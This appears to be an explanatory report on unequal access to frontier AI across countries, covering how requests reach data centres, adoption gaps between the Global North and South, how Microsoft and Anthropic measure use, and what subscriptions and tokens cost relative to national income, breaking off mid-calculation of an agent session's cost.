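# Unequal access to frontier AI across countries: prices, computing power and who benefits

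## What does access to frontier AI mean for a country?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Most people use these models through chatbots, typing or speaking a request in ordinary language and getting back an answer, a translation or a piece of working software. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the frontier models and sell their use to the rest of the world over the internet. For any other country, access therefore includes both whether its people can use the models and whether it owns any of the companies, chips and data centres behind them.

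### How a request travels

Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are good. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, while each request adds to the cost of inference.

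*A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026), a paper by the network equipment maker Cisco, traces the route of one question. The app on the phone packs the question with the earlier conversation and some hidden instructions from the app's maker. The phone sends this bundle to an internet provider, which passes it on to long-distance lines. From many countries, it then crosses a border, often through an undersea cable. A gateway checks the user's account, applies usage limits and regional rules, and helps direct the request to a model and a data centre. Ordinary processors there cut the text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Models process text in these units, and companies count them when they bill. Specialised chips then work through the whole request and generate the answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The answer streams back to the phone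 as it is generated.

Most of the delay before an AI model starts to respond occurs inside the data centre. In Cisco's worked example, the first token appears after about 350 milliseconds, and the network accounts for only 40 of those. Users far from the servers wait longer. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) puts network delay at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location. Someone typing to a chatbot will hardly notice a delay of even hundreds of milliseconds, but distance matters more for voice calls and for tasks that send many requests in a row.

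People can use some AI services through an ordinary telephone call, without a smartphone. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such call in Kenya. A farmer rings the service and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. One model transcribes her speech and another translates it into English. A language model then combines the question with a weather forecast and a planting calendar. Its answer goes back through translation and speech synthesis, and she hears it in Swahili 5 to 8 seconds later.

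### Who pays, and for what

Somebody pays a network operator to carry the request, and somebody pays for the tokens. The two bills often land on different people. Donner, in *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, distinguishes six ways of getting at a model:

- A software developer buys tokens through an API (application programming interface), the connection through which one program sends requests to another.
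- A consumer takes out a subscription, a flat monthly fee for use up to some cap.
- A technically skilled user downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and runs it on their own or rented machines.
- An employer, university or government pays for its members.
- An app maker buys the tokens and builds the AI into its own product, sometimes at no visible charge.
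- A large platform such as WhatsApp or Google search includes AI free and recovers the cost elsewhere.

Donner points out that two people using the same brand of AI may get different models, depending on how they pay. A free chatbot therefore gives people access to AI, but not necessarily to frontier AI.

### Five conditions of access

A person in any country benefits from a frontier model only if all of the following hold:

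1. The developer offers the service in that country, and no government forbids it.
2. The user can connect, which takes a device, electricity and a working network.
3. The user, or somebody paying on the user's behalf, can afford the device, the data and the tokens.
4. The model works well in a language the user commands.
5. The user can turn the answer to account: judge it, and act on it.

Other writers divide access differently. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) lists "four Cs" in which countries must invest: connectivity, compute, context (local languages and data) and competency. The list includes compute, which individual users don't need to own, but has no separate heading for permission, which domestic investment cannot secure if a foreign company or government withholds it. An older scheme starts from the user. *Digital Access is not Binary* (Roberts and Hernandez,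 2019) studied access to technology in the Philippines and broke it into five parts, which the development website ICTworks gives as availability, affordability, awareness, ability and agency. Awareness belongs on the list because people who have never heard of a tool will not use it, however cheap it becomes.

Researchers also distinguish a first-level divide, in who has access to a technology and adopts it, from a second-level divide, in what people do with it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that the second divide could matter for whole economies because using AI for work or schooling may build skills that using it for entertainment does not. The paper presents this as a question for further research.

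### One nurse

A nurse who runs a rural health post in a low-income country may be three hours from the nearest doctor. If a child comes in with a fever and a rash, she might want to ask a frontier model what to rule out first.

Someone with a good phone and enough money to pay for a frontier model still cannot use it if the developer does not serve her country or her own government blocks the service.

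Even if both allow it, she still has to connect. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar health worker, for whom a diagnostic app is useful only if she has a smartphone, power to charge it, a connection and the training to use it. According to *Strengthening AI Foundations*, 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. A telephone service like the Kenyan one might let her manage without a smartphone, but she could not send it a photograph of the rash.

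The next barrier is price, and even the connection can be unaffordable. In poorer countries a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, as Mahler, Wang and Weber report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Any charge for the AI is extra, and is usually set in dollars. Donner, who has long studied prepaid phone users, describes them as people who "dip and sip", always watching their balance. A nurse who pays this way will probably ration her questions, and if she asks only when she is already worried, she gets less from the tool than if she asked freely.

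If a mother describes symptoms to an AI model in a language that few web pages use, the model may misinterpret her or answer clumsily. Mahler and colleagues note that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and a disproportionate share of the good text that developers use to build models. Her question may also cost more, because the same sentence breaks into more tokens in some languages than in English.

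Even a prompt, clearly worded answer from an AI may not suit the clinic that receives it. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned its medical norms from data in high-income countries. Another tool, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than 20% of the pictures that nurses took because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training images. A correct answer also helps little if the health post has run out of the medicine. Evidence on this last point comes from farming. Collis and colleagues report a survey of more than 800 farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, in which half of those who had not applied the AI's advice blamed a lack of money or of supplies such as seed. A third of the farmers found the information hard to understand. The ordinary user probably finds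 it harder, since these farmers were comparatively well educated, and 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification.

Because the nurse needs all five conditions, a country's average score on each can be respectable while few people meet them all. If each condition held for 80% of nurses, and failures were independent, about 33% would meet all five (0.8^5). In practice, failures cluster. For example, a clinic without power is more likely than most to lack a network and a budget too. The share who meet all five would then be higher than 33%, though never above 80%. But those who fall short would tend to lack several conditions, so removing one barrier would help few of them; a clinic with no electricity, for example, can't benefit from cheaper tokens.

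### Using AI and owning it

If all of a country's nurses passed these tests, the country would be a full user of frontier AI, but it might not own any of it. The best-known US developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta. Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some developers, including OpenAI, have promised that their technology will benefit all of humanity.

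Computing power for AI is concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites estimates that the United States holds roughly three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15%. Mahler and colleagues cite a count that puts low-income countries' share of global data-centre capacity at less than 0.1% in June 2025. Most countries could not afford to catch up. The World Bank expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's annual output.

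The World Bank thinks most countries do not need to own frontier models or the infrastructure behind them. It distinguishes three options: adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the frontier by building models and infrastructure. Only the third requires spending on the American scale. The Bank also argues that the countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers were not always the ones that invented them. Mahler and colleagues point out that computing power is easily traded across borders, so a poor country can use AI that runs elsewhere.

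The position paper *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with AI chips on their soil gain priority in using them, legal authority over them and the power to tax them, while countries without chips must rent and forgo all three. This makes no difference to a nurse using a rented service on an ordinary day, but it matters to her government over a decade, because much of the profit and tax revenue goes abroad, and the decision to cut off the service can be made there too.

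Open-weight models somewhat reduce a country's dependence on foreign providers, because a developer cannot easily take back a model once people have downloaded it. But running the model still requires computing hardware, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the usual choice outside the leading countries as one between running limited models on conventional servers and sending data to a foreign provider through an API. A country can also be indispensable to the AI industry yet use and own little AI itself. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, according to World Bank figures, and tantalum is used in components of advanced chips.

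### Why the number of tokens now matters

When AI mostly answered questions, anyone who could use a good model had most of what it offered. Agents have changed that because they use far more tokens. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because each step feeds the accumulated history of the job back into the model. At the same price per token, if the chat cost a tenth of a cent, the agent's job would cost $1.20.

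AI models perform better when they can use more tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the total allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens and saw performance on software engineering tasks rise by about 25%. On mathematical and academic questions, with allowances of up to 5 million, the gain was about 22%. AISI also found that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take to do the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single score cannot describe a model, since the result depends on how much computing the tester allows. Similarly, if two clinics have the same model on the same terms, the one with the larger budget has the more capable assistant because it can pay for more tokens.

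Buying more tokens helps only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and eventually a plateau, and that models with more training score higher at any given budget. Money for tokens therefore cannot fully make up for a weaker model. Bai and colleagues also found that when an agent repeated the same problem, its most expensive runs succeeded no more often than its mid-priced ones, and often involved opening and editing the same files over and over. This is compatible with AISI's result, since a larger allowance lets an agent finish long jobs that a small one would cut short, but heavy spending on a particular job is often a sign that the agent is stuck.

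For someone on a prepaid balance, not knowing what an AI agent will cost may be as bad as the expense itself. A question to a chatbot costs little and brings some answer, but the user learns the agent's bill only when the work ends. Bai and colleagues note that the user owes it even if the agent has failed.

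## How wide is the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries?

Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Microsoft calls this share the diffusion rate, and it counts anyone who used a product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek during the period. The Global North here means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the Global South means the generally poorer countries that make up most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The latest update covers 147 economies and came out on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

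More than two-thirds of the world's AI users nevertheless live in the South, because only about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. This is also why the worldwide rate, 18.8%, was much closer to the South's rate than to the North's.

Rates of generative AI use vary widely between countries. The United Arab Emirates led in the second quarter with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3% and Ireland with 49.9%. Thailand reached 13.4%. Although the United States is home to most of the best-known frontier developers, its rate was only 33%, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

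Income predicts a country's rate of AI use well, but there are large exceptions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by AI use and by GDP per capita (economic output per person), where 1 would mean a perfect match. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply among countries with GDP per capita below $20,000. Yet South Africa ranked 46th in the first quarter of 2026, with a rate of 23.1%, as IT-Online reported. Japan ranked 48th, although its output per person is more than five times South Africa's.

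### Is the gap widening?

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The table gives Microsoft's rates of AI use in the North and South since the first half of 2025, with the gap in percentage points and the ratio of the North's rate to the South's.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
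| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South has grown in percentage points in every period, but the ratio between their adoption rates has barely changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, because it rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 points in the South between late 2025 and early 2026. Relative to their starting levels, those increases were 11% and 9%.

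When use grows by the same percentage in two groups, the group that started higher gains more percentage points. If use doubled everywhere from its latest level, the rates would be 57.6% and 32.4%. The ratio would still be 1.78, but the gap would double to 25.2 points. The gap in points tends to close by itself later, because a group in which nearly everybody uses a technology has little room left to grow.

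The gap in percentage points better shows how many people are missing out. Of every 100 working-age people, about 13 more use AI in the North than in the South, and so are exposed to its benefits and harms. The ratio better shows whether the South is keeping pace. By that measure, the South has roughly kept pace for a year but has not caught up. In the latest quarter, AI use grew slightly faster in the South than in the North (5.2% against 4.7%), though rounding in the published figures could account for much of that difference.

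AI use in the South rose by 0.8 percentage points in the latest quarter. At that pace, the South would reach the North's rate for the first half of 2025 (22.9%) around the middle of 2028, about three years later.

Which countries seem to be advancing also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists the ten countries that gained the most percentage points in the second half of 2025, and all ten have high incomes. Microsoft's later ranking, by percentage growth between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, includes Laos, Vietnam, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan in the top 15, but no African country. Use in Laos grew by 31%, from about 6% of working-age people to about 8%. In the United Arab Emirates it grew by only 18%, but that was a rise from 59% to 70%.

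### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Nobody has counted AI users in 147 economies. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the records that Windows computers send back to the company about how people use them, and scales these up to whole populations. The basic formula in Misra and colleagues' paper is:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

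Microsoft measures the share of people who use AI by counting visits to a list of AI services, including those of its competitors. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because they may do most of their computing elsewhere.

The paper estimates how many people have a computer or tablet by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, and then by the working-age population. It rescales the result to start at 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person. It then multiplies this by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, using data from the web analytics company StatCounter, and subtracts an estimate of the people counted on both kinds of device.

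Suppose 30% of a country's Microsoft users use AI and the factor for computers is 0.3. The estimate for computers is then 9% of the working-age population. If the country has twice as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic, the estimate for phones is 18%. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a phone and using it on a computer are independent, so 9% of 18%, or 1.6% of the population, do both. The final estimate is 9 + 18 − 1.6, or about 25%.

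In this example, the phone users make up most of the total, although the telemetry comes mainly from computers. The estimate assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their web use. Scaling up from computers may overstate AI use, because people who own computers are often richer and better educated than people who have only a phone. It may also understate AI use, because the method could miss people who use an AI assistant inside a messaging app and never visit an AI website. The problem is worst in poorer countries, where many people have no computer.

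Other parts of the method also affect the comparison between rich and poor:

- **The minimum of 0.1.** Misra and colleagues added it to avoid unrealistically low estimates for countries with very few computers. It means that the figures for the poorest countries partly reflect an assumption.
- **Missing telemetry.** Users can refuse to send diagnostic data. If a country's users agree to send it less often than the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global one. At half the average rate of agreement, the global figure gets half the weight. Very low rates occur particularly in parts of Europe, so the method probably understates use in some rich countries and thus the gap.
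- **Regional averages.** Only 111 of the 147 economies had enough data in 2025 for an estimate of their own. Nigeria's figure for that year, 8.71%, is identical to those of Ghana, Mali, Niger and several other West African countries, and is apparently an average for all of them.
- **Thin coverage.** Microsoft has limited telemetry from Russia and Iran, and to some extent from China.

These weaknesses matter most for claims about individual poor countries. For instance, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says adoption is low in Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access, and links this to the scarcity of digital text in their languages. But Misra and colleagues give Malawi the same rate as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so that figure is weak evidence about the effect of Malawi's languages. Laos is a better example because it has its own estimate.

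The North-South comparison is safer because it averages over many countries. Changes over time are probably also more reliable than levels, because a constant error mostly cancels out of the growth rate.

### People who are already online

Much of the gap exists because fewer people in the South use the internet. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the AI rates for early 2026 by these figures suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. This adjustment lowers the ratio of the North's rate to the South's from 1.79 to 1.30.

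If the Global South had as much internet access as the Global North, and its new internet users were as likely to use AI as those already online, its rate of AI use would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling, and Misra and colleagues caution that they may take up AI more slowly than earlier users did.

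Internet users in some of the least connected countries seem more likely to use AI than those elsewhere. Misra and colleagues found that an average of 23% of internet users used AI in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Pakistan, 33% of internet users but only 10% of working-age people used AI. In Zambia, the figures were 34% and 12%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in such countries is access, not a lack of demand.

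The demand seems real. Data from another company support the finding, as Google searches for "ChatGPT" were unusually common in Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Peru and Panama. But the exact percentages are unreliable, because dividing an uncertain estimate by a small online population magnifies any error. The paper's full table puts AI use among Burundi's internet users at 55%, well above Norway's 46%. Burundi's figure is almost certainly wrong, because it divides an average for East Africa by Burundi's own very low internet access. Misra and colleagues left countries with regional averages out of their group of 15, but the estimates they kept also depend on the scaling from computers to phones.

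The result also seems to conflict with the lower rate among internet users in the South as a whole, but the two calculations weight countries differently. The North-South figures describe whole populations, so India counts for far more than Zambia, while the comparison of the 15 countries weights each country equally. That comparison also sets the 15 against a group that includes many middle-income countries as well as rich ones.

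### How much people use it

The diffusion rate counts a person who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day. Measuring the amount of use takes a different kind of data. Anthropic has published such data for Claude in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The third report, with data from 2025, adjusts each country's use for its population:

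AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1% of use and 2% of the population would score 0.5, while a score above 1 means that a country uses Claude more than its population would predict. The United States had the largest share of total use, at 21.6%, followed by India, but the highest scores went to Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea.

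Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher GDP per capita had, on average, a 0.7% higher index of Claude use per person. Because these percentages compound, people in a country ten times richer than another would use Claude about five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Claude use is therefore somewhat less unequal across countries than income, but still very unequal.

The same calculation allows rough comparisons between particular countries. Singapore's GDP per capita is about 34 times India's and 53 times Nigeria's, according to the figures that Misra and colleagues use. Based on income alone, we would predict that Singapore uses Claude about 12 times as much per person as India and 16 times as much as Nigeria. These predictions come from the average relationship, and measured use can be well above or below them.

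In Microsoft's estimates for 2025, which count users, Singapore's rate was only about four times India's and seven times Nigeria's. One possible reason Anthropic's index shows a wider gap is that AI users in richer countries use it more. Another is that Claude's users may be more concentrated in richer countries than chatbot users in general. The index cannot separate these explanations because it measures total use of Claude, so a country with many occasional users can get the same score as one with a few heavy users.

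The elasticity also comes from comparing different countries at one time, so it does not show how a country's use would change if it grew richer. Anthropic notes that the countries using Claude most also have good internet connections and more office work, either of which could explain part of the relationship. Within the United States, where connections differ less, a state with 1% higher GDP per capita uses Claude 1.8% more per person. But income explains less of the variation between states than between countries, and Anthropic suspects that the mix of industries matters. Washington, DC, where many people edit documents and search for information at work, has the highest score in the country, at 3.82.

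A World Bank ranking divides each country's visits to ChatGPT's website by its number of internet users. Misra and colleagues note that Brunei, Suriname, and Saint Kitts and Nevis come out at the top, and suggest that a few very active users can raise the average in such small populations. The ranking also leaves out people who are offline, about a third of the world, so it understates the gap between whole populations.

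### What people use it for

Software development was the most common use of Claude in every country that Anthropic tracked, and it made up a larger share of use in poorer countries. People in richer countries tend to use Claude for a wider range of things, including education, art and design, office work and science, though Anthropic describes the pattern as noisy. Local differences can also be large. Brazilians, for example, used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average.

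One possible explanation is that programmers were the first to adopt Claude almost everywhere, and other people followed sooner in richer countries. If so, the mix in poorer countries will broaden as more people start using it. Another is that programmers in poorer countries can more easily afford good AI because they sell their work to clients abroad. Anthropic's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

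People in countries with low use were also more likely to hand a whole task to Claude, which Anthropic calls automation, and less likely to work through a task with it or ask it to explain something, which Anthropic calls augmentation. The difference remained after Anthropic accounted for the kinds of tasks involved, so poorer countries doing more coding does not fully explain it. Anthropic estimates that 1% more use per person goes with roughly 3% less automation. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which can hold only over a narrow range because it would imply that a country with twice the use automates about an eighth as much.

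Automation can be as valuable as other kinds of use. A small firm that gets a finished website from Claude may gain more than a student who discusses an essay with it, though someone who only collects finished work may build fewer skills. Anthropic does not know why the pattern exists, but suggests that early adopters may be more comfortable with automation. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* warns more generally that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services.

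### Whom the figures leave out

Anthropic's index is a poor measure of AI use in countries where people cannot easily use American services. Microsoft lists China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus among the places where such services face restrictions or where access to foreign technology is limited, and where many people use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues estimate that China had more than 195 million AI users in 2025, making it the world's largest market. A low score for Claude there would be due more to people using other products than to a lack of interest in AI.

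The index also covers only people who use Claude through its own app or website. Anthropic separately analyses requests from companies that build Claude into their software through the API, so somebody in Lagos who uses a local app built on Claude would not count towards Nigeria's score. Among these API customers, 77% of conversations involved automation, compared with about half on Claude's own site.

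Microsoft's method would similarly miss the Kenyan farmer who asks about her beans by telephone, because she uses several AI models but visits no AI website. If services like the one she uses spread, many more people in poorer countries could benefit from AI without much change in the diffusion rate.

The diffusion rate also counts users of free chatbots the same as subscribers to frontier models. People in poorer countries are less able to afford subscriptions, so the gap in the use of frontier models is probably wider than the gap in the use of AI overall.

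## What does frontier AI cost relative to income?

Subscriptions to the strongest AI models cost roughly the same number of dollars in most countries, but average income in the United States is about 80 times that in Uganda. Consumers still mostly pay by the month, while AI companies increasingly bill businesses by the token, as Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) explains.

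### Monthly plans

In January 2026 OpenAI charged $8 a month for ChatGPT Go, $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $200 for ChatGPT Pro, with local prices for Go in some countries. It added a $500 plan in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that from 30 October OpenAI also halved the $200 plan's usage allowance for Codex and Work, its tools for coding and office tasks, without lowering the price.

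Anthropic charges $20 a month for its Pro plan, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, according to AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026). Pro subscribers can use Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells to the general public, only if they buy extra credits. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, so the cheapest flat fee that includes Anthropic's frontier model is $100 a month.

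Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that ChatGPT has more than 50 million paying subscribers out of more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18.

### Prices per token

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens cost about five times as much and include the reasoning that many models write before they answer, so a short reply to a hard question can be expensive.

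| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The prices of the two most expensive models, the current flagships, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The prices of Opus and Sonnet come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the price of Luna, a small, cheap model, comes from OpenAI's late-September list.

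Suppose a user sends a 500-token question and gets a 500-token answer. With Fable, the question would cost 0.4 cents and the answer 2 cents, or 2.4 cents in total. The same exchange would cost 0.03 cents with Luna, which is 80 times less.

### How much income a plan takes

A standard way to compare prices across countries is to divide them by gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is everything a country's residents and companies earn in a year, divided by its population:

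Share of income = monthly price ÷ (GNI per capita ÷ 12)

A United Nations body, the Broadband Commission, set a target in 2018 that basic broadband should cost no more than 2% of GNI per capita. AI Governance for All's *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay on inequality in access to AI, applies this affordability threshold to ChatGPT subscriptions. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest income at which a plan passes:

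Minimum GNI per capita = monthly price × 12 ÷ 0.02 = monthly price × 600

A $20 monthly plan costs no more than 2% of GNI per capita in countries where GNI per capita is at least $12,000. A $200 plan stays within that limit only where GNI per capita is at least $120,000. The minimum is $60,000 for Anthropic's $100 plan, the cheapest that includes Fable, and would be $300,000 for OpenAI's $500 plan.

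The next table applies the formula to eight countries. It uses World Bank figures for 2023, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Country | GNI per capita | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $80,300 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Germany | $54,000 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Chile | $15,800 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Brazil | $9,100 | 2.6% | 26% |
| Indonesia | $4,900 | 4.9% | 49% |
| India | $2,500 | 9.6% | 96% |
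| Nigeria | $1,900 | 13% | 126% |
| Uganda | $1,000 | 24% | 240% |

Incomes have changed since 2023, but probably not enough to move any of these countries across the 2% line. Among the countries where the cost exceeds 2% of income, Brazil is closest to the line, and its average income would have to rise by about a third to reach it.

At least 86 economies pass the test for the $20 plan, which requires a GNI per capita of $12,000, so the essay's "handful" of wealthy nations is too low. The World Bank classed these 86, about 40% of the world's economies, as high-income on 2023 figures because their GNI per capita was above about $14,000. But most of the world's people live in countries that fail the test, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

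The essay's other claims hold up better. It finds that the $200 plan passes the affordability test in no country, and even Norway, one of the richest, had a GNI per capita of only about $102,000. It also names Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti among the countries where a year of the plan costs more than the average annual income. The same is true of Nigeria and nearly true of India.

The 2% threshold is open to question. The Broadband Commission chose it for a basic connection, and a $200 AI plan is a premium product that few people need. The essay also treats anyone who cannot afford a plan as having no access to the model, although people can get access through employers, universities or free versions. But subscribers must also pay for a connection. In a country where mobile data alone takes well over 2% of people's income, even a cheap AI plan adds to a bill that is already too high.

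### Why averages make the plans look cheaper than they are

A small number of high incomes pull up the average, so the typical person has less than the average. Suppose one person has an income of $10,500 a year and nine others have $1,000 each. Their average income is $1,950, about the same as Nigeria's. A $20-a-month plan would take 12% of that average, but 24% of the income of each of the nine.

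Some people in rich countries can't afford frontier AI either. The essay finds that the poorest 10% in the United States cannot afford even the $20 plan by the 2% rule, although it costs only 0.3% of the country's average income. By the same rule, only the top 20% of earners can afford the $200 plan.

GNI also includes money that never reaches households, such as profits that companies keep. A poor household spends most of its income on food and other necessities, so giving up 2% is harder for it than for a rich one. But GNI per capita is averaged over everyone, including children and others who do not earn, so an average worker may earn more than that amount. In poorer countries, however, that worker usually supports more people.

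Adjusting incomes for local prices would be misleading here. Economists often make that adjustment because rent and meals cost less in poor countries. Cheap meals raise a Ugandan's standard of living, but they do not lower the price of something sold in dollars.

### Exchange rates, cards and taxes

Anthropic charges for its API only in US dollars, so the price in local currency moves with the exchange rate. The dollar rose from about 460 Nigerian naira in early June 2023 to about 1,500 in February 2024, which raised the price of a $20 subscription from about 9,200 naira to about 30,000. Most Nigerians' pay did not triple over that period. The World Bank averages exchange rates over three years when it converts incomes into dollars, so the table probably makes AI look more affordable in Nigeria than it was after the naira fell.

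Anthropic lists a credit card as the only payment method for its individual plans, and few people in low-income countries have one. Its prices also exclude tax, and banks often charge a fee for payments in a foreign currency. With a 15% sales tax and a 3% bank fee, for example, a $20 plan costs $23.69, which raises the income needed to meet the 2% threshold from $12,000 to about $14,200.

Discounts for paying in advance favour people with savings. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* listed the Pro plan at $200 for a year, compared with $240 for twelve monthly payments. In Uganda, $200 is more than two months of average income. Someone who subscribes only in some months pays the higher monthly rate.

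### Why spending can rise while tokens get cheaper

AI keeps getting cheaper, yet many heavy users have seen their bills grow. Both can be true because the bill depends on three things:

Spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

The price of a given level of AI ability has dropped quickly. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship in May 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 is far more capable and costs 73% less. It also scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in Anthropic's comparison and costs 40% as much.

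The price of the best available model has fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, because the best model keeps changing. Anthropic's most expensive generally available model cost $15 for input in May 2025 and costs $8 now, a fall of 47%. People who always want the newest flagship get a more capable model each time, but they save much less.

The number of tokens used per task has also risen. Reasoning adds tokens to each answer, and agents use many times more. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Even if the price per token fell by half, switching from the chat to the agent would raise the bill 600-fold. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. Better models can save tokens on a given job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports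 better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But users may respond by giving the model longer tasks.

When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) applied the idea to AI, with Uber as an example. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. In an Asia Times essay, the investor Nilesh Jasani says American businesses' spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and early 2026.

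More recent data suggest that companies have started to economise. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes figures from Ramp, which handles business spending. American businesses on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41%. At the lower price, total spending rises only if the number of tokens grows by more than 69%. The top-spending 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

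Ramp's figure is an average of what businesses paid, so it falls both when developers cut prices and when customers switch to cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Part of the 41% drop therefore comes from businesses switching away from frontier models, and a customer who stayed with the newest flagship would have saved less.

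Even after cutting back, the top 1% of firms spent about $7,200 per employee on AI each month, which is more than seven years of average income in Uganda.

Jasani argues that generative AI is the first major technology of the modern era to become more expensive and more concentrated as it spreads. Token prices have fallen since his essay, which counts against the claim that AI is becoming more expensive. His claim about concentration is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's new top tiers cost more than the old ones and its $200 plan now buys less. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, links those changes to a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage would favour the customers who can pay most.

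### What an agent costs in hours of pay

Anthropic gives an example of a one-hour coding session in which an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the session would cost:

- $0.40 for input (50,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000)
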